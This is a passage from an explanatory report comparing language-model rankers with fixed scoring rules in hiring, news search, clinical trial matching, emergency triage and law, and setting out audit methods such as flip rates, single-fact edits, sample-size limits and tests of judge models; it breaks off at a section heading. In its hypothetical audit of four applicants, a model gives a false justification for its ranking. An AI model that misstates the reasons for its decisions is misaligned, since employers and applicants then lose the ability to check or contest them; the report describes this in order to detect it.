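Lexical matching was very stable but about as accurate as a coin toss. Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger candidate far more often, but rewording changed its choice in almost 30% of comparisons. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were clearly more accurate than both lexical methods. Phi-3.5-mini beat only TF-IDF, and the remaining differences could be due to chance.

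Chen and Xiao warn against treating stability as quality. They also point out that the test made it easy for lexical matching to stay stable, because the rewording kept many phrases from the job criteria and therefore the words that BM25 counts. If a rewrite had replaced "phlebotomy" with "taking blood", BM25's scores would have changed much more.

Not every fixed rule is as inaccurate as BM25 and TF-IDF. Those two rely on word counts, but the candidates also differed in years of experience and in the strength of their achievements, which word counts measure badly. As a check on the benchmark, Chen and Xiao wrote another fixed rule that looked for the exact skill and task phrases and took account of years of experience. It had a validity of 1.000 and a flip rate of 0. They don't count this as a success, because the rule used the same facts they had used to make some candidates stronger than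 others. But it does show that a weighted score makes no ordering errors once the right facts are in the right fields, so the difficulty lies in filling in those fields from real résumés.

The models' flip rates include every change in a result, even one that corrects a mistake or turns a tie into a narrow win. The 255 basic comparisons cover every pair among the six candidates for each of 17 jobs, so a fifth of them are between candidates with equal qualifications, where either result is arbitrary. Even if all of those had flipped for Llama 3.1 8B, they would account for only 20 percentage points of its 29.6% flip rate, so at least about 12% of its comparisons between unequal candidates must have changed.

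The effect could be larger in real hiring, where one applicant may submit a résumé polished by AI and another a badly converted file, whereas Chen and Xiao always compared two résumés in the same style. For Qwen2.5 7B, jumbled text changed the result of 47% of the comparisons, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and extra words 25%. The rates for larger, leading models could be much lower.

### Eight articles on one topic

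In search, a comparison between a model and a fixed rule often depends on which documents an earlier program found. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) avoided this by giving every method the same eight news articles for each query. Professional editors had already grouped the articles by topic and written a summary of each group, and the first sentence of the summary served as the query. There were 345 groups, and each method saw up to 600 characters of each article.

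One of the fixed rules was BM25. The other was maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which tries to avoid choosing articles that repeat one another. It picks one article at a time by a score of roughly this form:

score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the most similar article already picked

Suppose two newspapers print nearly the same agency report about a flood, and a third interviews residents. BM25 might rank the two agency reports first and second. MMR would pick one of them, then might rank the interviews second because the other report adds little to the first.

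The researchers asked three models to rank the articles by relevance alone. The table shows how closely their rankings agreed with the two rules. It also shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of the query's words BM25's top three articles contained.

| Model | Tau with BM25 | Tau with MMR | BM25's lead in query words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 5.7 |
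| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.0 |

Eight articles make 28 pairs. A tau of 0.41 means that GPT-5-mini and BM25 ordered about eight of those pairs differently, and Llama and BM25 differed on about eleven. So the models weren't simply reproducing lexical matching. The nearly identical figures for MMR add little evidence, because Arat and Sefer used BM25's scores as the relevance part of MMR.

BM25's lead in query words is to be expected, since those are the words it counts. Arat and Sefer also used a measure based on meaning, which compared the top three articles with each sentence of the editor's summary. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, BM25 led Llama by 0.007 and the other two models by 0.002 or less. But the measure may not separate good rankings from bad ones well. Even a random order scored only 0.014 to 0.019 below the models, probably because all eight articles were about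 the same thing.

GPT-5-mini's top three articles repeated one another slightly more than the top three from either rule, while Llama's top five repeated one another slightly less than BM25's. Neither is a mistake, because the prompt included nothing about repetition.

Arat and Sefer present the study as a description of how models rank, and it can't show which ranking was better because it had no human judgements of relevance. Each model also saw each group of articles in only one order, so some of the disagreement may come from that order. To decide between the rankings, people would need to rate the articles without knowing which method had favoured them.

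### Clinical trials and treatment plans

A fixed rule can match patients to clinical trials only on facts that someone has coded. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* describes MatchMiner, a tool at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that matches patients to trials using genetic test results from their tumours. Patients usually need a trial when their cancer has progressed, but evidence of progression appears only in the prose of radiologists' reports. *SatIR* (2026) describes a system that turns trial criteria into formal conditions, but its last step uses a language model because some criteria depend on clinical judgement. It is therefore hard to compare a rule directly with a model, and many of the available comparisons involve people or mixed systems.

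The largest practical test with 2026 data compares a model-based system with clinicians. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0, the successor to the system described earlier, at a cancer centre in Illinois between February and July 2026. For each of 27 patients, clinicians searched for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 worked from the same notes. A board of specialists reviewed both lists and recommended 54 trials. TrialGPT 2.0 alone had found 37 of them, the clinicians alone 9, and both 8. The number of patients with at least one recommendation rose from 11 to 21.

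This is better evidence than agreement with an existing score, because specialists judged each suggestion on its merits, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone enrolled in a trial or benefited from one. Of the 339 trials TrialGPT 2.0 suggested, 45 made the final list. The board found only 12 unsuitable under the trials' own criteria. It passed over the other 282 even though the patient was eligible, for example because standard treatment was a better choice.

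In three cases, all the recommended trials came from the clinicians because TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the criteria too literally. It excluded one patient from a trial of first treatments because the notes mentioned earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians realised that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumour was effectively untreated. The language model missed the kind of exception that critics expect a formula to miss.

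In another part of the study, clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 assessed 100 patients for nine trials each. TrialGPT 2.0 matched the reference labels on 89.0% of the 900 pairs, and clinicians working without it matched them on 94.2%. But the clinicians had an advantage, because the reference labels were a consensus that included their own assessments. TrialGPT 2.0 made 11 of the most serious mistakes, confusing a highly recommended trial with a poor fit, and the clinicians made 16.

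*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares rules with a model by swapping one for the other inside MedDEx, a system that plans cancer treatment from clinical guidelines. Fixed rules calculate the cancer's stage and select the part of the guidelines that applies, and a language model writes the plan. When a language model made the selection instead, agreement on treatment plans fell by 4.7 percentage points. When the researchers removed the stage calculator, the share of exactly correct stages fell by 18.8 points, but agreement for the whole process fell by only 1.3. Presumably many wrong stages were close enough to lead to the same treatment. A fixed rule can therefore be much more accurate at one step without improving the final decision much.

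The choice of fixed rule also affects the comparison. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tried four ways to turn TrialGPT's labels for separate criteria into a single yes or no. The strictest accepted a patient only if the model had marked every inclusion criterion as met. The most permissive accepted a patient unless the model had marked an inclusion criterion as failed or an exclusion criterion as applying. If a patient meets eight of ten inclusion criteria and the notes don't mention the other two, the strict rule rejects the patient and the permissive rule accepts them. The permissive rule worked best on the development cases. All four rules used the same labels, so a comparison using the strict rule would have made the model look worse than it was.

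Law offers a similar comparison in which the right answers are known. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model extracted the facts from 949 test cases and a program applied the legal rule to them. This method got 900 cases right (94.8%) and was more accurate than having language models do the whole task. The advantage was largest when a rule had several separate conditions, and small when it had only one, because the program then had nothing to combine and the result depended on the model's reading. The result comes from the paper's own system, so independent confirmation would be useful. *Confidently Wrong* also states that its argument would be substantially weakened if a language model alone scored 95% on the same tasks.

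### Emergency triage

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with the Emergency Severity Index levels that 25 physicians had assigned to 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, matching the physicians' level for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa was about 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones.

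An accuracy of 61.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients fall in the middle of the scale. In the Boston emergency records that Pokharel and colleagues used for their second study, 55% of patients were at level 3, so a program that assigned level 3 to everyone would be right 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The Greek hospital's mix of patients may be different.

Pokharel and colleagues had three models compare 500 of the Boston patients in pairs. Each model's rankings from two runs agreed closely, with a tau of about 0.90. As with the households, they don't report how well the rankings matched the official levels.

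Whether a mismatch with the official level counts as an error depends on the task. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave models the index as a procedure to follow exactly:

1. A patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment is level 1.
2. A patient who is at high risk, confused or in severe pain is level 2.
3. For everyone else, estimate how many kinds of resources they will need, such as blood tests or scans. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more lead to the last step.
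4. The patient is level 3, unless a vital sign is outside the safe range for their age, in which case they are level 2.

Under these instructions, a model makes a mistake if it puts a patient with a dangerous heart rate at level 3. The last step is simple enough for a program to apply. The second and third steps require judgement, so two careful physicians can follow the procedure and assign different levels. If a model and a physician disagree at those steps, either could be wrong.

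Invented patients avoid this problem, because researchers can decide in advance how urgent each case is. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 invented cases, some with misleading details. Cases like these could test a fixed rule just as easily. But the correct answers still come from experts' opinions, and there are no real patient outcomes to check them against.

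The most important outcome in triage is what happens to the patient. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) separates systems that reproduce clinicians' triage decisions from those that predict which patients will deteriorate. Researchers have already tested some fixed rules as predictors of deterioration, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for vital signs outside set ranges. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* reports that in emergency departments NEWS has an AUC of 0.88 for predicting death within 24 hours, 0.86 for death within 48 hours and 0.77 for death at any time in hospital.

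Those figures can't be compared with the kappa of 0.47 from Thessaloniki, because they measure how well deaths were predicted, while the kappa measures agreement with physicians. A fair test would rank the same patients by NEWS and by a current language model, using only information available on arrival, and record both rankings before treatment began. Researchers could then see which ranking placed the patients who deteriorated nearer the top. They would need to count emergency treatment as well as deaths, since some patients may survive because staff rightly saw them first.

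The model would also need to rank the patients twice, once using the vital signs alone and once using everything in the notes, because NEWS uses only vital signs and a few other simple observations. If the model outperformed NEWS only when it also had notes mentioning, for example, crushing chest pain on arrival, the advantage would come from the extra information, and a fixed rule with a field for chest pain might do just as well.

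## How can a ranking be tested for faithfulness to its inputs?

An employer can test whether a ranking follows from the applicants' files by changing the files in ways that should have a known effect, such as removing a qualification or duplicating a file, and checking whether the ranking changes as expected. The employer doesn't have to wait to see who does the job well. The table lists six tests in the order an auditor could run them.

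| Test | Failure it detects | What it can't detect | Result for a weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pairs with a known order | Choosing the weaker option | Wrong weights, if one option is at least as good on every criterion | All correct |
| 2. Identical pairs | Preferences based on names, file numbers or position | A model that calls too many pairs equal | All tied |
| 3. Reshuffled lists | Order dependence | Mistakes that occur in every order | No changes |
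| 4. Irrelevant rewording | Sensitivity to style or layout | Mistakes that survive rewording | No changes, if the recorded values stay the same |
| 5. Single-fact edits | Facts that count too much, too little or in the wrong direction | The influence of a fact when another fact is enough to produce the same result | Changes exactly where the weights predict |
| 6. Claim checks | Fabricated claims in the justification | True reasons that had no effect on the ranking | No false claims, if the record is right |

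A weighted score passes all six tests by design, even if its weights are poorly chosen, because the tests take the employer's weights as given. Lexical matching would pass the second and third but can fail the first and fourth, as BM25 did in Chen and Xiao's study.

Single-fact edits come after reshuffling and rewording because their results are hard to interpret without knowing how much those changes alone affect the ranking. If reshuffling alone changes candidate A's rank in a third of runs, a single change in rank after an edit to A's experience is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

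### An audit of the four applicants

Suppose the employer audits the model that returned the ranking B, D, A, C and wrote that D ranks above A because D has more experience. The intended weights are 0.5 for experience, 0.3 for skills and 0.2 for availability. Unknown to the employer, the model in effect uses 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

None of the four applicants is at least as good as another on every criterion, so the employer has to make pairs with a known order. The employer copies each file three times, lowers a different score by 0.1 in each copy, and asks the model to compare each copy with its original. The original should win all 12 comparisons, and it does, because the model gives every criterion some weight. B and C also make a useful pair. C has more experience, but B ranks higher whenever experience gets less than 62.5% of the total weight, so most employers would agree on the order.

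For the second test, the employer submits two copies of B's file under different applicant numbers, and the model ranks them as tied. If the prompt used in practice requires a winner, each copy should win about half the time. Castleman and colleagues similarly expect roughly equal selection rates across demographic groups when a screener could reasonably pick either of two candidates.

The auditor should also report how often the model declares a tie between unequal items. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language models' ratings with workers' ratings. Llama 3.3 70B tied all but 5.1% of the pairs on which the workers had a clear preference. It was right on 63.1% of the pairs it ordered, but its accuracy across all the pairs falls to 50.7% if each tie counts as half right, barely better than guessing.

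The employer then tries all 24 orders of the four files and gets B, D, A, C every time. Rewording the files, for instance by listing availability first or writing 0.8 as "80 out of 100", doesn't change the ranking either. With real résumés, someone must check that the rewording preserved the facts. Chen and Xiao also required that no rewritten résumé reveal the candidate's intended level of competence, and that the systems being tested not be used for the rewriting.

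The fifth test finds the problem. The employer changes only A's experience and compares A's place in the model's ranking with the place A would have under the intended weights.

| A's experience | A's intended score | A's intended place | A's place in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.78 | First | Second |
| 0.8 (true value) | 0.68 | Second | Third |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | Third | Third |
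| 0.6 | 0.58 | Last | Third |

Applicant A should fall from first to last, but the model moves A only from second to third, so it gives experience too little weight. Real CVs don't come with scores from 0 to 1, and an employer can rarely predict an applicant's exact place. The employer can still predict the direction of the change, because losing relevant experience should never help an applicant. The employer should also make an irrelevant edit to the same file for comparison, as Rastogi did.

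The sixth test shows that the justification is false, since D has less experience than A. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), on automated job interviews, describes a procedure that automates part of this check by matching quotations exactly. The procedure also requires the decision to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

If the model had written that D ranks above A because D is more available, the claim would have passed. To find out whether availability affected the ranking, the employer would lower D's availability from 1.0 to 0.5 and run the ranking again. D's score under the model's weights would fall from 0.71 to 0.56, below A's 0.65, and the two would swap places. For a full test, the employer would also change facts that the justification leaves out.

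### How many pairs are enough?

Twelve correct comparisons out of 12 are weaker evidence than they look. If a model gets each pair wrong with probability p, and the pairs are independent, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in n pairs. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is above 30

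If a model makes no errors on 12 test pairs, the upper limit on its error rate is 22%. The limit falls to about 5% with 60 pairs and about 1% with 300. A single error in 60 pairs raises the limit to about 8%. The limit for each group the employer cares about depends on the number of pairs in that group. If the 300 pairs cover ten jobs equally, each job has only 30, and a model that makes no errors in the test could still have an error rate of nearly 10% for any one job.

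The more familiar margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is badly misleading here. It comes out as zero when there are no errors, even though 12 pairs are too few to show that the model never makes any. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using this margin for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, 300 correct answers on résumés that differ by three qualifications don't establish a 1% limit on the error rate for résumés that differ by one.

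### Ten versions of one résumé

The limits assume that the pairs are independent, but the 12 pairs in the example come from only four files. If a model misunderstands a phrase in A's CV, it will probably misunderstand it in every version of that CV, so ten versions would give little more information than one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school maths questions, each made by filling in a template with different names and numbers. When a test of 100 questions used 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score between tests was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 questions were instead ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points.

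A standard formula from survey research estimates how much the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions per source, and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent items.

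For the maths templates, ρ was about 0.74. If it is the same for résumés and an employer tests 60 pairs, made from ten versions of each of six base pairs, the design effect is 7.7 and the 60 pairs give about as much information as eight independent ones. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 32%, compared with 5% for 60 independent pairs. But Qiu also studied programming tasks from the same software project, where ρ was about 0.04. With that value, the 60 pairs are equivalent to 45 independent ones, and the limit is about 6%. The value for résumés could be anywhere in between, so an employer should estimate ρ from a pilot.

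*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how alike the related items are. If all versions of a résumé succeed or fail together, each résumé counts as one observation. However, this correction needs a reasonable number of sources. With ten maths templates, Qiu found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time without correction, and 85% of the time when the calculation resampled whole templates. Estimating ρ beforehand from other questions brought this close to 95%. When money is limited, adding more base résumés usually helps more than adding more versions of each.

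Chen and Xiao's hiring study has 1,250 comparisons but only 17 occupations, so they resampled whole occupations to calculate their intervals. They estimated BM25's validity at 0.488, but it could plausibly lie between 0.37 and 0.60. They call even these intervals exploratory.

Repeating a prompt helps measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it doesn't add independent cases. Twenty answers about one pair are evidence about that pair only. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 responses to each short description of a person and treated each set of 200 as one cluster when calculating the uncertainty.

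Related résumés also cause a problem when an employer adjusts a prompt on some files and tests it on others. If versions of one résumé are in both groups, the prompt is partly tested on material used to adjust it. Qiu at first split templates within each difficulty level, so most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared in the test data at a different difficulty. Splitting by original question fixed this.

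### Testing the system as employers use it

An audit is evidence only about the set-up tested, so an employer who audits one prompt and then uses another has little idea how the second will perform. In Chen and Xiao's study, switching to the chat format Gemma 2 2B was trained on raised its validity from 0.287 to 0.576 with the same résumés. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, replacing pointwise prompts with worked examples and listwise ranking raised the correlation with workers' ratings by 0.04 to 0.11.

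List length also matters, because a model may handle four files well but not forty. A small test pool can also make some tests impossible to fail. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that if the pool is no larger than the shortlist, every candidate makes the shortlist whatever the auditor changes. With four test applicants and five interview places, even a ranking based on surnames would not affect who gets an interview.

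The audit also has to use the employer's cutoff. If the employer will interview two candidates, an auditor who tests only the top choice will miss any mistake the model makes about the second.

Full tests are expensive, and a short audit can help decide where to run them. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) found that a model's responses to five documents predicted how it would respond to a sequence of 45 others. Because the audit can miss problems, the paper recommends full tests of the cases the audit flags and of some it doesn't. It also recommends repeating the audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

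### Would a new set of shuffles give the same result?

Suppose an employer tries to find the vacancies with unstable rankings by ranking the applicants for each vacancy twice, listing them in a different order each time, and checking whether the two rankings disagree. Two runs may reveal little about how other orders would affect the ranking.

Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested the idea with two open 7-billion-parameter models and two recommendation datasets. Each model ranked lists of 20 items, with each list presented in eight different orders. Du measured how much each list's top ten changed between two of the orders, then checked whether this predicted how much it changed across four others. The correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28, depending on the model and dataset.

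When the four orders included the original two, the correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72. The increase comes from reusing the same measurements, as the formula for Du's instability score shows:

score for four orders = ½ × score for the first two + ½ × score for the other two + ¼ × squared distance between the two pairs' averages

If the first two orders are the ones the employer already tried, their score is included in both of the figures being compared, as if a student's first two exam marks were used to predict an average that includes them. Du fixed the orders and the analysis before generating the new rankings, so the result doesn't come from picking convenient orders afterwards.

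Basing the prediction on four orders instead of two clearly helped in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The two-order score predicted how far averaging over new orders would move a list, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.43, but it didn't reliably predict whether the move would improve the list. The measure Du used for improvement was how fairly the list divided attention between popular and less popular items.

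These correlations concern which lists are unstable, so a few random shuffles of many lists could still give an estimate of a model's average order dependence. But an employer can't conclude that the ranking for a particular vacancy is stable just because two shuffles produce the same ranking. If the list is too long to try in every order, the employer should at least test any warning score on shuffles that weren't used to calculate it. Du didn't test larger models or other list lengths, where two runs might be more informative.

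### When the checker makes mistakes

Auditors often use a language model to mark another model's answers, even when a program could do it. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' memory of long conversations that included pictures. On questions that required listing events in chronological order, a language model judge accepted 27.5% of the answers, but a program that checked the exact order accepted only 15.0%.

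The judge never rejected a list that the program accepted, but almost half the lists it accepted had an error. Many of these were nearly right. The order B, D, A, C for the four applicants is a near miss of this kind, so a lenient judge would accept it and miss the one ordering error the audit was meant to find.

Comparing the first judge with a second from another company did little to reveal the first's leniency, because the two agreed on 96.4% of a sample of 800 answers to all kinds of questions. The 661 ordering answers came from only 24 questions, so the two acceptance rates could be quite different with other questions. But the error is clearly towards leniency, and Ren and colleagues found the same bias, usually milder, on other questions with exact answers.

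*ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about property, describes the opposite mistake. Its judge rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, although the order didn't matter. It also accepted lists as answers to "how many" questions. Yet for each of the four models tested, the judge's overall score was within about 0.3 percentage points of the exact-matching score. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, so an auditor should compare individual answers as well.

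A program is better for comparing two orders, but it must read the answers correctly. At first, Rastogi's program sometimes recorded a model's choice as the option the model had just rejected. Checking a sample by hand would catch many such faults.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Some claims have to be checked by a reader, and a second model seems the natural choice. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five models judged the same material, including student essays and chatbot replies, against written criteria, and the researchers compared their judgments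 with human ratings.

The researchers took the 12 most confident mistakes that a decision model called Jev made on each of seven sets of ratings. Three language models judged these 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the mistakes had been independent, about 50% would have done so. This expected rate is high because it allows for each language model's general habits, such as marking too low. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the language models repeated 86.5% of the confident mistakes, compared with an expected 48%.

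More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these mistakes. Combining the verdicts of several judges never clearly improved on the most accurate one. Sending a decision model's less confident verdicts to a language model didn't help much either. Even with the confidence threshold chosen to give the best possible result, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge among the decision model and the three inexpensive language models.

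Suppose a model writes 100 justifications and ten contain a false claim. A checker that independently misses half of them leaves five, but one that shares nine of the ten misunderstandings leaves nine, and the employer then has two models that agree on those false claims. The 96.0% figure applies to one model's most confident mistakes in a different task, so it isn't an estimate for hiring. It does show that a checker can have a different design or maker and still not be independent.

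An employer can test a checker by planting errors. If the employer changes "C has the most experience" to "B has the most experience" in some justifications, the checker should flag all of those and none of the correct ones. Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make, so the checker also needs to be tested on real mistakes that people have found by reading the files.

### Agreement with unreliable raters

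The human ratings in these comparisons also contain mistakes. Suppose raters put 80% of pairs in the right order. A perfect model would agree with them on 80% of pairs. A model that is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, would agree on 62%, made up of the 56% that both get right and the 6% that both get wrong. But a model that shares the raters' biases, such as favouring longer CVs, could agree with them on more than 80% and look better than the perfect one. The 80% figure is realistic, since experts in Roy and colleagues' hiring study matched the intended order about that often.

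Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. When every model gives the same answer and the raters disagree, the models could be right, so some of the shared mistakes that Rao and Callison-Burch found may be mistakes by the raters. Rater disagreement can't explain the errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

One of their datasets shows how misleading agreement with human ratings can be. It contains long answers to questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time. The three language models matched them 65% to 72% of the time, and none was significantly better or worse than the rule. Individual raters matched the average of the other raters 55.4% of the time, so the models seem to outperform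 people if agreement is the only measure.

On another dataset, giving every chatbot reply the same mark was right 60.0% of the time, while the best of the three language models was right 54.6% of the time. The method used to combine ratings can also affect the result. For a set of student essays, 46.8% of the average ratings were exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's marks were nearly half a level too low on average when the researchers rounded these ratings up, and almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

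An employer who uses human ratings can guard against some of this by having several people rate each pair independently and reporting the results for unanimous pairs separately. The employer can also measure how often the raters agree with a simple rule that ignores qualifications, such as always choosing the longer CV. If that rule agrees with the raters as often as the model does, the model's agreement is no evidence that it used the qualifications.

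## When should each be trusted, and when should they be combined?

An employer has to choose a ranking method before there is anything to audit, and the right choice depends mostly on the task.

A fixed rule works best when people agree on the criteria and the facts are already in a database. If the employer has recorded the four applicants' scores and settled on weights, a language model can at best reproduce the arithmetic. When the evidence is free text, a rule can't score it until something has extracted the relevant facts, and word matching does that badly. The employer can instead use a language model to extract the facts from each CV and a fixed rule to weigh them.

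The gap between options also matters. Applicants A and D are 0.02 apart, so a slightly different weight or one misread fact would swap them, whichever method ranked them.

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Someone who gets poor search results can scroll down or search again, but a household that wrongly misses out on housing may spend months in a shelter, and a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a mistake.

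If the people affected may contest a ranking, they need something specific to dispute, such as a recorded fact or a published weight, rather than a model's overall impression. Automated checks are of limited help so far. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), nobody had yet designed a system combining language models with formal logic to check whether the explanations that public agencies give people are legally adequate.

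| Task | Method | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria, facts recorded as data | Fixed rule | Arithmetic, and decades of studies comparing rules with people | Strong for consistency, weak for beating current models |
| Agreed criteria, facts in free text | Model extracts the facts, rule ranks | Medical and legal experiments, many with synthetic cases | Moderate |
| No agreed criteria, mistakes easy to reverse | Model ranks, averaged over shuffled lists | Search and recommendation experiments | Moderate |
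| Long list with a few firm conditions | Rule filters, model orders the rest | Common practice, few direct comparisons | Weak |
| Options close together | Person decides, or the options share a place | Hiring tests in which models failed most often on near-equals | Moderate that models fail, weak that people do better |
| Mistakes hard to reverse, or result open to challenge | Rule ranks, explanation comes from its arithmetic | Mostly reasoning from how rules work | Weak |

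Hiring usually fits several rows at once, because CVs are prose, the best applicants are often closely matched, and employers rarely reverse a rejection. So an employer may need more than one of the designs below.

### One applicant in two combined designs

In the most common combination, a model extracts the facts and a rule ranks the options. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes calculating medical scores in the same two stages. A clinician or a model reads the patient's record to answer a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. One example is LACE, which uses four facts to estimate a patient's risk of being readmitted to hospital soon.

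Suppose the employer uses this design for a job that requires ten skills. Each skill counts for 0.1, each year of experience counts for 0.1 up to ten years, and full-time availability counts as 1. The model must support every fact with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the CV. In A's CV, the model finds eight years of experience, half-time availability and six skills. One of the skills is phlebotomy, which the CV describes only as taking blood from 30 patients a day. The rule then gives A 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.68, so A comes second and gets the last of two interviews.

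If the model misses phlebotomy, the rule correctly calculates A's score from an incorrect count of five skills. A scores 0.65, so D gets the interview instead with 0.66.

In another design, the rule ranks and the model only puts the rule's calculation into words, which helps to reveal such mistakes. A program gives the model A's contributions (now 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10), the gap of 0.01 to the last interview place, and the list of skills it didn't find. The model turns these into a short letter. A sees phlebotomy listed as missing and points to the sentence about taking blood. The employer corrects the record, A's score rises to 0.68, and A gets the interview. A could not have spotted the mistake from a letter that only mentioned stronger candidates.

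The letter faithfully explained the score even though it was wrong about A. The model could also add something that isn't in the calculation, such as a remark about leadership. A program can check the numbers in the letter, and a fixed template would prevent such remarks.

### Filtering first, or referring close cases

A rule can also filter the options before a model orders the rest. This suits conditions that allow no trade-off, such as holding a nursing licence, and it shortens the list the model has to process. But if the filter wrongly removes an applicant, the model can't correct the mistake because it never receives that applicant's CV. The order of the remaining applicants can also still depend on the order in which the model receives their files. *InsertRank* (2025) combines the two methods more closely for search by giving the model each document's BM25 score along with its text.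 The model can then take word matches into account, but no fixed weight determines how much they count.

In the last design, the system ranks the clear cases and refers the close ones to a person, which requires a definition of "close". With a weighted score, the employer could refer any pair within 0.03 of each other at the interview cutoff. That would send A and D to a person, but not B, who leads A by 0.07. Asking the model to abstain is riskier, since Castleman and colleagues found that several models often picked a winner between equally qualified candidates. A second model may add little, because models share many of their mistakes.

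The person needs new information too. A recruiter may learn something that separates A and D by phoning them, but may do little better than chance by only rereading the same two files. Interviewing both would be fairer than choosing from the files alone.

### What a combination inherits

A rule that depends on a model's reading inherits the model's errors. If the model reads each of n requirements correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, then:

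probability that all n are right = p^n

With five requirements, each judged with 95% accuracy, the chance of judging all five correctly is 0.95^5, or 77%. Nearly a quarter of applicants would have at least one mistake in their record.

Real accuracy can be lower. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested three models on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, each with 185 fields to fill in. One model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0% of fields right on average, and a research assistant got 98.4%. By the formula, the model would fill in any five fields correctly 47% of the time, and the assistant 92%. But the model's errors were clustered, with accuracy below 65% on a few reports, so its true figure is probably higher than 47%.

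Many mistakes also leave the ranking unchanged. If the model had missed one of B's skills, B would have scored 0.72 and still come first. A single error matters more with a hard filter, because wrongly marking one requirement as absent removes a qualified applicant. Wrongly marking a requirement as present lets an unqualified applicant through, and Roy and colleagues' checklist test shows that some models often make this mistake.

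Using several models doesn't necessarily catch a misreading. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) combines language models with a program that applies Dutch insolvency law to decide whether a debtor's transaction can be undone because it harmed creditors. In one of ten test cases, all three models concluded that the debtor's knowledge of the harm had not been proven, so the program returned the wrong verdict. The rule was sound, and comparing the models would not have exposed the error because they agreed.

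How the employer divides up the reading can also affect its accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared several ways of judging an answer against a reference text. When completeness mattered, splitting the answer into claims and checking each one was less accurate than a single overall judgement. Splitting the reference text and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the overall judgement on one set of questions. If this carries over to hiring, the model should look for each of the employer's requirements in the CV rather than check each of the CV's claims, which could all be true even if a required licence is missing.

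### Extraction plus a formula against a model alone

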